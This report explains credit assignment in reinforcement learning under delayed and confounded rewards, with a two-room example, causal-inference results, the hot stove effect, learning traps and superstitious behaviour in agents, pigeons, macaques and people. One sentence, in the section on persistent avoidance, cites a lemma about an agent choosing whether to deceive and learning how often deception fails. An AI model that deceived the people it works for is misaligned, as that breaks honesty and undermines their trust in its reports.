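# Credit assignment under delayed and confounded rewards in reinforcement learning

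## What credit assignment is, and how delay and confounding disturb it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error, using numerical feedback to adjust its actions. Credit assignment is the part of this process that involves working out which earlier actions or situations caused an outcome. This would be easy if every action took effect at once and nothing else influenced the outcome. In many real tasks, the outcome comes late and often depends on things the program has no record of. The program can then attribute a bad outcome to a harmless situation and keep avoiding that situation long after any reason for caution has gone.

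### The learning loop

A reinforcement learner works in steps. At each step it is in some *state*, meaning the situation as the learner records it. It chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The state then changes and the loop goes round again until the episode ends (an episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game). The learner's aim is a large *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

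$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, every reward counts in full.

The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *value* of a state is the return that the policy obtains from there on average:

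$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the average runs over the occasions on which the learner is in state $s$. If the average runs only over those occasions on which it also takes action $a$, the result is the action value $q^\pi(s,a)$. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two, or how much better the action is than what the policy usually manages in that state:

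$$\mathrm{adv}^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$$

Nobody hands the learner these quantities. It keeps estimates $V(s)$ and corrects them as it goes. *Monte Carlo learning* waits for the episode to end and then moves the estimate a little way towards the return that actually followed:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* does not wait. It uses the next reward plus the learner's own current estimate of the next state's value as a stand-in for the rest of the return. The *TD error* is the difference between this stand-in and the present estimate:

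$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The learner then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of this error to its estimate for the state. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between variance and bias. A complete return is an unbiased sample, but it includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode, so it varies widely from one episode to the next. The TD target varies less, but errors in the estimate it uses make it biased.

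### From Minsky's question to a definition

Marvin Minsky gave the credit assignment problem its lasting formulation in 1961. A game of chess has one definite measure of success, but each win or loss results from a vast number of internal decisions, and a program that learns from the result needs a way to divide the credit among them. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could get one-millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that a machine limited to such tasks would be a weak problem-solver. He advised defining success locally, so that the program learns from each part of the task, and training it on a graded sequence of problems.

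Later authors have rephrased the question many times. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen versions and find that they agree on the informal idea but part ways over the number that should express it. Their own definition makes credit assignment the problem of learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Formally, they start from a function $K(c, a, g)$ that takes a context $c$ (usually the state), an action $a$ and a goal $g$, and returns a measure of the action's influence. The learner has a function $\widetilde{K}$ of its own with adjustable parameters $\phi$, typically a neural network, and the problem is to find parameters for which

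$$\widetilde{K}(c, a, g, \phi) = K(c, a, g) \quad \text{for all } c, a, g.$$

The survey's definition leaves $K$ open, so it can be the action value, the advantage, or any of several less common measures. It does so because a good measure should point the policy in the right direction and also be something the learner can estimate from its experience, and these two requirements conflict.

Assigning credit also differs from learning to act well, since an agent can have an optimal policy without identifying which of its actions affect the return. The survey illustrates this with a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the reward. After a correct first move, all later actions lead to the same return, so every one of them is optimal but none makes a difference.

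### Two rooms and a skipped inspection

In a small example of how credit assignment goes wrong, a controller first either inspects a machine or skips the inspection, then enters room A or room B. The episode ends when it leaves the room, and only then does it receive a single reward. Skipping the inspection lowers that reward by 10, and entering room B lowers it by 1. The choice of room has no other effect on the reward.

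The controller sometimes runs late, and when it does, it tends to skip the inspection and take A. Half of all episodes go through A. The controller had skipped the inspection in 50% of the A episodes and in 10% of the B episodes.

A learner now studies the controller's log in order to value the two rooms. The state it uses for this says which room the controller is in and nothing more, so it contains neither the lateness nor the inspection. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a hundred typical episodes look like this:

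| Room | Inspection | Episodes | Return from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | skipped | 25 | −10 |
| A | done | 25 | 0 |
| B | skipped | 5 | −11 |
| B | done | 45 | −1 |

The average return from A is $(25 \times -10 + 25 \times 0)/50 = -5$, and the average return from B is $(5 \times -11 + 45 \times -1)/50 = -2$. Monte Carlo and TD learning both converge to these averages, because only one reward remains after the room and TD learning has no later estimate to bootstrap from. By these estimates, B is better than A by 3.

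Suppose instead that the learner chooses the room and everything else stays the same. The controller inspects or skips before it reaches the rooms, so the choice of room cannot change how often it skips, which is in 30 of every 100 episodes. Always going to A would therefore give an average return of $0.3 \times -10 = -3$, and always going to B would give $-1 - 3 = -4$. Room A is better by 1, the charge for B. The table shows the same difference among skipped inspections and among completed ones. Only the pooled averages rank B above A, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

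The estimated advantages also have the wrong sign. The logged controller earns −3.5 on average, so the learner computes an advantage of −1.5 for entering A and +1.5 for entering B, when the correct values are +0.5 and −0.5. If it acts on these estimates, it will always enter B and get −4 instead of the predicted −2, which is worse than the logged controller's average. Its estimate for A will stay at −5 because it will never enter A and collect the data to correct it.

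### Delay, noise and confounding

The two-room example lets us separate delayed, noisy and misleading feedback, which people often discuss together, because we can switch each one on or off.

*Noise* is variation in the outcome that is unrelated to the action being evaluated. Suppose the penalty struck at random in 30% of episodes, whatever the controller did. A single visit to A would then give 0 or −10, a poor estimate of the expected outcome, but the average over many visits would approach −3. Its standard error is about $4.6/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, so roughly 0.46 after a hundred visits and 0.05 after ten thousand. Noise therefore slows learning, but a learner with enough data can overcome it. Pignatelli and colleagues group highly random environments with those where reward is rare, because in both most actions have little influence on the outcome. They treat delay separately, because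 a delayed outcome may depend on the learner's actions every time but arrive late.

*Delay* is the number of steps between an action and the reward it causes. It can arise because success requires many further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door. It can also arise when the outcome is already settled but the reward arrives late, as with the skipped inspection. In that case the learner has to ignore whatever happened in between, and most methods do this poorly because they give more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) calls time an imperfect proxy for relevance. In a task that demands precision, one wrong action can ruin a long run of correct ones, and the learner then lowers its estimate of the correct ones too.

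Delay alone does not put the two rooms in the wrong order. If the controller chooses its room by tossing a coin, skipped inspections precede A and B equally often, in 30% of episodes each. In those episodes the learner lowers its estimate for a room that did not cause the low reward, but it does this at the same rate for both rooms, and the averages are −3 and −4.

*Confounding* breaks this balance. A confounder is a variable that influences both which action the learner or controller takes and what outcome follows, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. Here the confounder is lateness, which both sends the controller into A and makes it skip. More data does not help. The standard error of A's average is $5/\sqrt{n}$, so after ten thousand visits the learner's estimate is within about 0.05 of −5, which is the wrong number for choosing a room.

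In this example the reversal needs delay and confounding together. If the penalty came at the moment of skipping, it would lie before the room and the return from the room would not include it. The pairs below are the average returns from A and from B in each of the four cases:

| | Penalty at the moment of skipping | Penalty on leaving the room |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss decides the room | 0 and −1 | −3 and −4 |
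| Lateness sways the choice of room | 0 and −1 | −5 and −2 |

In this example, only the bottom right-hand case makes the better room look worse. (A cruder learner that credits every step with the whole episode's total would lose the protection in the left-hand column.) In general, confounding can mislead a learner in a single step with no delay, and the clearest illustrations of it are of that kind.

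### When a value tells the learner what to do

An observer who sees the controller walk into A, and knows nothing else, should expect −5, because the choice of A is evidence of lateness and lateness is evidence of a skipped inspection. It is a mistake to use that forecast to decide where to send the controller, because an order to enter A is not evidence of lateness.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build their whole treatment on this difference between seeing and doing. In their notation $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ among cases where action $x$ happened to occur. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone sets the action to $x$ from outside, which cuts whatever normally decides the action and leaves every other mechanism alone. For the rooms,

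$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{A}] = -5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid do(\text{A})] = -3.$$

Their first example is a clinic with two treatments and negligible delay. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Patients on treatment 0 recover if they are younger than 0.4, while on treatment 1 the limit is lower, say 0.3. Treatment 0 is better because it would cure 40% of all patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1. In the clinic's records, however, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since all of them are too old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. A learner without access to patients' ages would therefore pick the worse treatment.

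Confounding can also completely hide the difference in reward between actions. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a manager restocks a store each day, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the order and the profit. In the records, the average daily profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order. When the learner sets the order itself, so that the errors no longer affect the order, the average is 0.82 for one order and 0.18 for the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's long-run return is 1, compared with 8.2 for the best policy.

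The inventory records satisfy the Markov property, the usual check on whether a problem suits reinforcement learning, which means that given the present state and action, the past adds no information about what comes next. The property also holds, with different numbers, when the learner acts. Bareinboim and colleagues study a causal structure in which hidden factors may affect both actions and what follows. They prove more generally that for any environment with this structure, another produces the same observed transitions and average rewards but responds differently to intervention. Without some assumption about causes, no amount of passive data can distinguish the two.

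The standard assumption, *no unmeasured confounder*, is that everything that affects the logged action is either in the recorded history or is noise independent of the system's other hidden influences. A second assumption, *positivity*, is that each action had some chance of occurring in every recorded situation. When both hold, an average over the log within each recorded situation equals the average the learner would get by acting. The two-room log satisfies positivity, with fifty visits to each room in a hundred episodes, but it violates the first assumption because lateness affects the choice of room and is missing from the state. Recovering −3 and −4 from such a log requires additional information or assumptions.

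Pignatelli and colleagues similarly note that action values in general measure a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which makes them easier to learn than causal influence but more brittle when the environment changes. A learner can therefore solve the credit assignment problem exactly as they define it, with the action value as its measure $K$, and still prefer room B, because its estimates would be accurate everywhere but would estimate the wrong quantity for the decision.

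If the learner chooses the rooms itself, using a rule that depends only on the recorded state, no hidden factor influences the choice, and its new visits to A would average −3. However, positivity fails as soon as the learner stops entering A.

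## How a safe state is blamed and why the avoidance lasts

Persistent avoidance develops in two steps. A learner first comes to underestimate a state's value, through misattribution, bad luck or a change in the environment. It then avoids the state, so it never collects the returns that would raise the estimate. The avoidance can last even if every later update is correct, because none of those updates concerns the avoided state.

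### The two rooms under new control

Suppose the learner from the two-room example now takes over the machine, deciding both whether to inspect and which room to enter, and learns by the Monte Carlo method. In the log, episodes with an inspection had an average return of −0.6 and episodes without one averaged −10.2, so it correctly learns to inspect every time. Only skipping an inspection ever reduced the return by 10, so both rooms are now safe, with a return of 0 in A and −1 in B.

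The learner still takes its estimates for the rooms from the log, so it chooses B. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for B is within 0.01 of the true return of −1 after fifty visits, while its estimate for A is unchanged.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the log | −5 | −2 |
| True average with the old inspection habits | −3 | −4 |
| True return once the learner always inspects | 0 | −1 |
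| Estimate after fifty more episodes | −5 | −1 |

The learner earns 1 less than it could in every episode for as long as it runs. Its estimates don't show this loss, because its estimate for B is −1 and it receives −1. B also now appears better than A by 4, up from 3.

The learner now undervalues A by 5. Confounding accounts for 2 of this and the switch to regular inspection for 3. Confounding alone would have kept it away from A, since even the −4 that B returned under the old inspection habits is better than its estimate of −5 for A. The switch alone would have done no harm, because a learner that started from the unconfounded averages of −3 for A and −4 for B would have gone to A and found that it returned 0. Its estimate for B would have stayed at −4 instead of −1, but this would not have reduced its reward, since B is the worse room anyway.

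A single chance visit to A would raise the estimate only from −5 to −4.5, so the learner would go back to B. Raising the estimate above −1 takes sixteen visits, or 201 if the learner weights all returns equally, including the fifty returns already in the log.

A lemma in *Epistemic Traps* (2026) generalizes this situation. It concerns an agent that can act honestly or deceptively and does not know how often deception fails. If the agent never deceives, any failure rate it considers possible is a stable estimate, because no observation contradicts it. If it deceives with any positive probability, its estimate settles on the true rate, or on the nearest value it considers possible. In the same way, any estimate for A below −1 keeps the learner in B, where it can't learn whether −1.5 or −500 is closer to A's true value.

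### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists call this pattern the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that the apparent aversion to risk and change common in people and organisations need not come from a trait like risk aversion. Anyone who repeats what worked and drops what did not will become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

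The bias arises because a learner corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. It keeps choosing an option it overrates until disappointing results lower the estimate, but it avoids an option it underrates and so gets no results that would raise the estimate. The learner can still correct an underestimate if the option looks best despite it. The estimate for B from the log was also too low, at −2 instead of −1, and the learner corrected it by visiting B.

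Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias, because the learner keeps trying options it would otherwise drop. But such a learner also stays longer with options that really are poor.

None of this requires misattribution. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of someone who attends one dull talk in a good lecture series and never returns. The talk was dull and did belong to the series. The person's only mistake is judging the series by one talk, which is a sampling error.

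It is less clear how readily people show the effect with a single uncertain option. Rich and Gureckis say that researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, while Denrell, in later work, describes the experimental support as good. People may partly protect themselves by exploring early, when information is most useful.

### Sampling less is enough

Avoidance can also be partial. A firm that has had bad experiences with graduates of one university may keep hiring them, but in smaller numbers. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that this reduction is enough to bias the firm's estimate of those graduates.

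In the model, a learner draws $k$ payoffs whose true mean is $u$ and computes their average, $\bar{x}_1$. It then draws $n$ more, where $n$ is larger the better the first average was, and averages everything it has seen. Given the first average, the final one has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2 \mid \bar{x}_1] = u + \frac{k}{k+n}(\bar{x}_1 - u).$$

A fraction $k/(k+n)$ of the initial error therefore survives. After a good start $n$ is large and little of the error remains, while after a bad start $n$ is small and much of it does. Averaging over all possible starts gives

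$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1, \frac{1}{k+n}\right).$$

For any distribution of payoffs, the covariance is negative whenever $n$ strictly increases with $\bar{x}_1$, so the final average is biased downward.

In Denrell's numerical example, the true mean payoff is zero. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected final average is −0.141 and 58.7% of learners end up below zero, even though each learner simply averages its payoffs. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large.

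The result also holds for updates with a fixed step size $\alpha$. If the starting estimate is unbiased, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the error from the first round remains after the second.

Bayesian learners are more careful and allow for the size of their sample. They start from a probability distribution over the possible means and update it by the rules of probability. Denrell showed that their beliefs are unbiased on average, because any shift they could predict would already be part of the belief. Most of them still finish below the prior mean. In a simulation with the same sampling rule, and with true means drawn from a normal distribution around zero, 53.4% of Bayesian learners ended with a negative belief when the payoffs had variance 1, and 57.7% when they had variance 5, although only half of the true means were negative. The average still balances because the negative beliefs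 are based on few draws and stay close to zero, while the positive ones are based on many draws and range further from it.

If a learner only visits room A less often, its bias still fades as it collects more samples, but if it stops visiting entirely, it gets no new samples and the bias remains.

### Even the best learner can be wrong

Better design reduces such errors but cannot remove them. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2018) studied why evolution has left people vulnerable to anxiety disorders. They modeled a fox that comes across one burrow after another. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, worth +1, or a badger, worth −1. The fox can dig or walk away, which is worth 0. In a good environment a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox starts out thinking the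 two environments are equally likely. It has a 5% chance of dying at each step, so future rewards count for slightly less than present ones.

Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox is 75% sure that it is in a bad environment. The next dig would lose 0.25 on average, but the fox should dig anyway, because it may learn that many profitable burrows lie ahead. Once the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits, it is 90% sure, and the best policy is to stop. It then learns nothing more, so its belief stays at 90% for the rest of its life.

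Meacham and Bergstrom computed what a population of such foxes believes after 20 burrows. In the good environment, 11.1% wrongly think the environment is probably bad, while in the bad environment only 0.2% wrongly think it is probably good. The larger figure matches the chance that badgers ever lead by two when they turn up a quarter of the time. Their chance of ever taking a lead of one is 1/3, so their chance of ever leading by two is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. The opposite error is rarer because an overly optimistic fox keeps digging and soon meets the badgers.

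A more persistent fox could wait until badgers led by three, which would cut the share of false pessimists to 1 in 27, but it would earn less. Nine in ten of the foxes that reach a lead of two are in the bad environment, and they lose more from the extra digging than the tenth fox gains. Meacham and Bergstrom conclude that any rule more optimistic than the optimal one lowers the expected payoff.

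The foxes attribute each bite to the right burrow, so their problem is sampling. In a second version of the model, the fox can listen before it digs, which helps somewhat. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good environment and only slightly louder in the bad one, so the sounds reveal a little about which environment the fox is in. No fox stays wrong forever, but the asymmetry remains after 20 steps, with 8.8% false pessimists and 4.5% false optimists.

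*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) contains a similar theorem about a learner that uses the Gittins index, a score that combines an option's expected payoff with the value of the information gained by trying it. If a bad outcome is rarer than a certain critical probability, the learner either experiments forever and estimates the outcome's probability correctly, or stops at some point and overestimates it.

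These results assume an unchanging world, but room A became safe after the learner formed its estimate. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) studies learners that know their world changes. While such a learner gathers no information, its belief drifts towards a long-run value. It gathers information again if its belief reaches a point where doing so is worthwhile. Under some conditions there is a "trap region", an interval of starting beliefs from which the learner never gathers information. Learners that start outside it cycle endlessly between learning and drifting. An ordinary value estimate does not drift, so the room's estimate stays at −5 unless the learner visits again or generalises from other states.

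### How blame spreads to similar states

A learner with many states, particularly one that uses a neural network, generalises what it learns about one state to similar states. This can make the problem worse, because the learner can come to avoid states in which nothing bad has ever happened.

Rich and Gureckis studied this in a setting with no noise and no delay. Each item has four features that are either present or absent, which makes 16 kinds of item. Approaching an item that has both feature 1 and feature 2 gives a reward of −5, and approaching any other item gives a reward of 1. A learner that has approached a few bad items may notice that they all have feature 1 and stop attending to feature 2. It then avoids everything with feature 1, including four harmless kinds of item, and so never sees the evidence that feature 2 matters.

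The first simulations of this trap used ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, in a version that learns which features to attend to. The model developed the trap when it received feedback only on the items it approached, but not when it received feedback on every item. When it received as much feedback as the trapped version, but on randomly chosen items, it developed no lasting bias, so the trap came from which items received feedback rather than from too little feedback. Switching off the attention learning also prevented the trap, though the model then took longer to learn to avoid the bad items.

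The researchers then ran the task with 101 people, who played beekeepers. On each of 64 trials, participants saw a cartoon bee and chose whether to harvest its hive. Friendly bees gave honey worth 2 cents, and dangerous ones, a quarter of the total, stung for a loss of 10 cents. One group learned the outcome only when they harvested, and the other learned it on every trial. In a later test without feedback, the group with full information chose correctly on 81.5% of trials and the other group on 71.5%. The less accurate group's choices matched a single-feature rule 83% of the time, against 74% for the group with full information, so more guessing alone does not explain its errors. Its members also estimated that 36% of hives were dangerous, on average, compared with 28% in the other group, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

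The trap's effect on earnings was harder to demonstrate. The two groups did not differ significantly in points earned, partly because a few people with full information harvested almost everything and earned fewer points as a result. The error itself has proved robust. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) found that people still fell into the trap despite several interventions meant to prevent it. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a successful repeat of the paper's first experiment by Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023, in which the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 originally.

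By this report's definitions, the bee task involves misattribution as well as selective sampling, because people blame one feature for an outcome that two features produce together. Their selective sampling then makes them less likely to see evidence that would correct the error.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, ran a similar bee task with 214 adults but, most importantly for room A, changed the rule partway through without announcing it. For example, the danger might move from two-legged bees with single wings to two-legged bees with double wings. Someone who avoided all two-legged bees would not see this change. Among those who received feedback only on bees they approached, 21 people had a rule of that kind when the change came. Nineteen of them still followed it at the end, six blocks of 16 trials later, and none reported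 noticing a change. Of those who had worked out the full rule beforehand, 69% noticed. Their odds of learning the new rule were eight times as high, though with so few people the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 40. In a second experiment, priming participants to expect a change did not help.

Adults may be especially prone to this lasting avoidance. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned the task's true structure better. The extra exploration can be harmful, as it was for the persistent fox.

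### Avoidance in artificial agents

Reports of artificial agents with odd aversions describe similar behaviour that arises in quite different ways.

Delay was the cause in an early case from deep reinforcement learning. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained five agents on each of several games designed to mislead them. The agents used A2C, a widely used algorithm at the time, which makes an action more likely when its estimated advantage is positive. In the game Invest, an agent collects coins and can invest them by walking onto one of three bankers. The banker takes the money at once and pays back more later:

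| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in game ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

At the start of training the agents moved at random, bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well. Their scores then fell as they learned to avoid the bankers, first blue, then red, then green. This order follows the length of the delay rather than the size of the payment, since red takes the most. The agents had attributed the immediate loss to the bankers, but not the later gain.

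All five agents eventually returned to the green banker, but after investing, each ran to a far corner and waited until the money arrived. The corner had no effect on the payment. The walk took about as long as the delay, so the agent was in the corner when the reward came, and the corner received the credit. Some agents settled on the top corner and others on the bottom one. They never returned to the red banker, which had the best overall return. Misattribution through delay started the avoidance, and lack of sampling would explain why it lasted for red and blue. This account rests on recordings of play and on the training curve. The researchers did not test it, for example by changing the delay after training.

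In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), the avoidance came from a penalty that the researchers designed. Their agent moved through a simulated street scene in which some states end the episode without any negative reward. They gave a memory network 38 short recordings of an approach to danger and 38 harmless ones. The agent received a penalty whenever its recent behaviour resembled the dangerous recordings closely enough to pass a threshold. When the threshold was low, even a vague resemblance triggered the penalty.

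Sanchez and colleagues report that a low threshold "traumatizes" the agent, so that it never approaches the feared states and reaches its goal less often. They compare this with generalised anxiety in people. Their figures support only part of this account. Episodes lasted 129 steps on average at the low threshold, 135 at the middle one and 108 at the high one, compared with 115 with no penalty, so the agent survived longer at the two lower settings. However, average task reward was 0.001 or less in every condition, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy had reached 0.769. They also write at one point that the low-threshold agent found the goal consistently. The experiment therefore cannot show that excessive fear kept the agent from reaching a goal it would otherwise have reached.

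A designed penalty also changes what the agent learns from visiting a state. The learner gets a reward of 0 when it enters room A, which improves its estimate. But the fearful agent gets the penalty again whenever it approaches a harmless state that resembles a dangerous one, so further visits reinforce its avoidance.

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a "phobia" in a program that plans routes and does not learn values. The program searches for food on a 10 × 10 grid using the A* algorithm, which finds the path with the lowest total cost. Some of the food is poisonous. After eating poisonous food, the program marks the place with a memory that adds to the cost of crossing it. It has the whole map but still takes detours around the marks. In one run it made 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away, and in another it made 5 moves to one target when a different one was 4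 away. The built-in memory cost explains both detours, without any confounding or misleading delay. These two illustrative runs show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often, or whether the marked cells were still worth avoiding.

### When staying away is right

An avoided state may of course really be bad, and checking has a cost. Suppose the learner in room B thinks there is a probability $p$ that A now returns 0, and otherwise believes that A still returns −5. Suppose also that one visit would settle the matter. If A is safe, the learner gains 1 in each of the $N$ episodes it has left. If not, it loses 4 once. The visit is worthwhile when

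$$pN > 4(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ the learner should test the state if it has more than 36 episodes left, and with $p = 0.01$ if it has more than 396. Avoidance is right when few episodes remain, when the state is very probably bad, or when a bad visit would do far more damage than a good one could repay. If the damage is irreversible, the test may not be justified however many episodes remain. The same logic applies to Meacham and Bergstrom's foxes. False pessimism becomes more common among them as the harm from a badger grows relative to the gain from a rabbit, and as future rewards count for less.

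Some tasks require permanent avoidance. In *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, Ameloot (2016) considers agents that succeed only if they eventually stop receiving aversive signals. The A-learning algorithm permanently rules out an action the first time it leads to such a signal, or to a situation with no permitted action left. Ameloot's motivating example is an action that gives a reward of +5 hundreds of times in a row, then a reward of −10 hundreds of times in a row. An ordinary value learner with a fixed step size repeatedly switches between favoring and avoiding this action, while A-learning drops it at the first aversive signal. Ameloot proves that if some rule avoids every aversive signal, A-learning will never discard it.

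The guarantee depends on what the agent can observe. If A-learning ran on the two rooms with only the room as its input, it would rule out a room after entering it once without an inspection. Doing this in both rooms would leave it with no permitted room, although both are safe after an inspection.

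## Misattribution in animals and people

Experimenters who design a task know which action caused each reward, so they can check which actions an animal or person credits. Such experiments show that animals and people often identify the true cause but also credit other things they did at about the same time. Related work examines why they keep avoiding things that have become safe.

### Rewards that strengthen the wrong response

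Under the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, animals tend to repeat actions that lead quickly to a reward. In 1933 Thorndike described a complication, the *spread of effect*. People responded to each word in a list with a number, and the experimenter called each answer right or wrong. On later runs through the list, people repeated a wrong answer more often if it had come just before or just after a right one. Critics later argued that habits of guessing numbers in sequence could produce part of the pattern.

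In 1948, B. F. Skinner reported an experiment in which he gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned in circles, for example, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be making some movement when the food arrived, and that the food strengthened that movement, so the bird was more likely to be making it when the next food came.

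John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour in more detail. Their pigeons behaved in various ways early in each interval, but nearly all of them pecked as the food came due. Early in training the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived. On Skinner's account this habit should have grown stronger, but pecking replaced it. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) note in their review *Avoidance learning* that pigeons will also peck at a light that regularly precedes food, although pecking has no effect on the food. Much of what Skinner saw may therefore have been the normal behaviour of a pigeon expecting food. The game-playing agents of Bontrager and colleagues, which waited in a corner for a banker's payment, are a clearer example of superstition because they had no feeding instincts that could explain the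 habit.

### Macaques that credit the neighbouring choice

*Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (Walton, Behrens and colleagues, 2010) measured the spread of effect much more precisely. Six macaques played a three-armed bandit, a task in which each of three options gives a reward with its own probability. The options were pictures on a touchscreen, new in every session, and the best one changed about halfway through the 300 trials. The researchers then removed the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, from three of the monkeys and tested all six again.

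The operated monkeys still learned which picture was best at the start of a session, but after the best picture changed, they failed to settle on the new one. They switched between pictures 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery, and in the first half of the session they followed the rises and falls in the best picture's value as well as the other monkeys did. These findings do not fit earlier theories that such animals cannot give up an old choice or do not register missing rewards.

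To find out where the credit went, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which in outline has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A on trial } n)}{1-P(\text{A on trial } n)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ combines the choice made $i$ trials ago with the outcome received $j$ trials ago, and $\beta_{ij}$ measures how strongly that combination affects the present choice. When $i = j$, the choice and the outcome come from the same trial. The terms with $i > j$ measure how much an outcome affected the monkey's estimate of an option it chose on an earlier trial, and those with $i < j$ do the same for an option it chose on a later one. If a learner always credits the right choice, only the five terms with $i = j$ affect its present choice. A further term covered longer-term trends.

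Before surgery, the five correct pairs had the largest weights, but the other pairs also had weights above zero. Removing the orbitofrontal cortex sharply reduced the weights for the correct pairs and left the others about the same. The spread of effect was already present before surgery, and the monkeys relied on it afterward.

After a long run on picture A and a single try of picture B, a normal monkey is more likely to stay with B if B was rewarded. In the operated monkeys, a reward for B increased the likelihood of returning to A, and this effect was stronger after longer runs on A. The reward did not make them more likely to choose the third picture, C, so they were not choosing at random. With only three monkeys in each group, several key comparisons barely reach statistical significance, but their results are consistent.

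Crediting a reward to neighbouring choices does little harm while a learner keeps choosing the same option, but it credits the wrong options when the learner switches between them. Walton and colleagues therefore expected a deficit even in a task that never changed, if scarce rewards led the monkeys to try several options. They tested three unchanging tasks, and the operated monkeys learned more slowly only in the one with the lowest reward rate.

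The same problem could keep the learner from correcting its estimate for room A in the two-room example. Suppose it visits A once after a long run in B and gets 0, but credits this return to whichever room it visited most in the last five episodes. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for B rises from −1 to −0.9, while its estimate for A stays at −5. A's estimate would start to rise only on the third visit in a row. Unlike the finding about the orbitofrontal cortex, Walton and colleagues' regression is directly useful for artificial learners, because anyone with a log of choices and rewards can fit it and look for weight on the wrong pairs.

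### People who know the cause and still credit something else

Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, found the same mixture in healthy people. Thirty participants watched shapes cross a screen one at a time and could select a shape for a small cost. Any reward for a choice arrived three seconds later, often after the participant had made another choice. Participants knew about this delay and had practised with it. Other rewards, shown in a different colour, came at random, and participants were told to ignore them.

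Participants mostly credited the right choice. A reward about three seconds after they chose a shape made them much more likely to choose it again. A reward within 1.5 seconds of a choice also made them more likely to repeat it, though by less, even though they knew the choice could not have caused the reward. A poor sense of time does not explain this, because rewards that came slightly too late, 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after a choice, had no effect.

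Participants also credited shapes they had chosen often. A reward caused by a different shape normally made them less likely to choose shape A, but not if they had chosen A often in the last 30 trials. When random rewards were frequent, participants selected more shapes in general. These tendencies were largely uncorrelated across participants, which suggests separate mechanisms.

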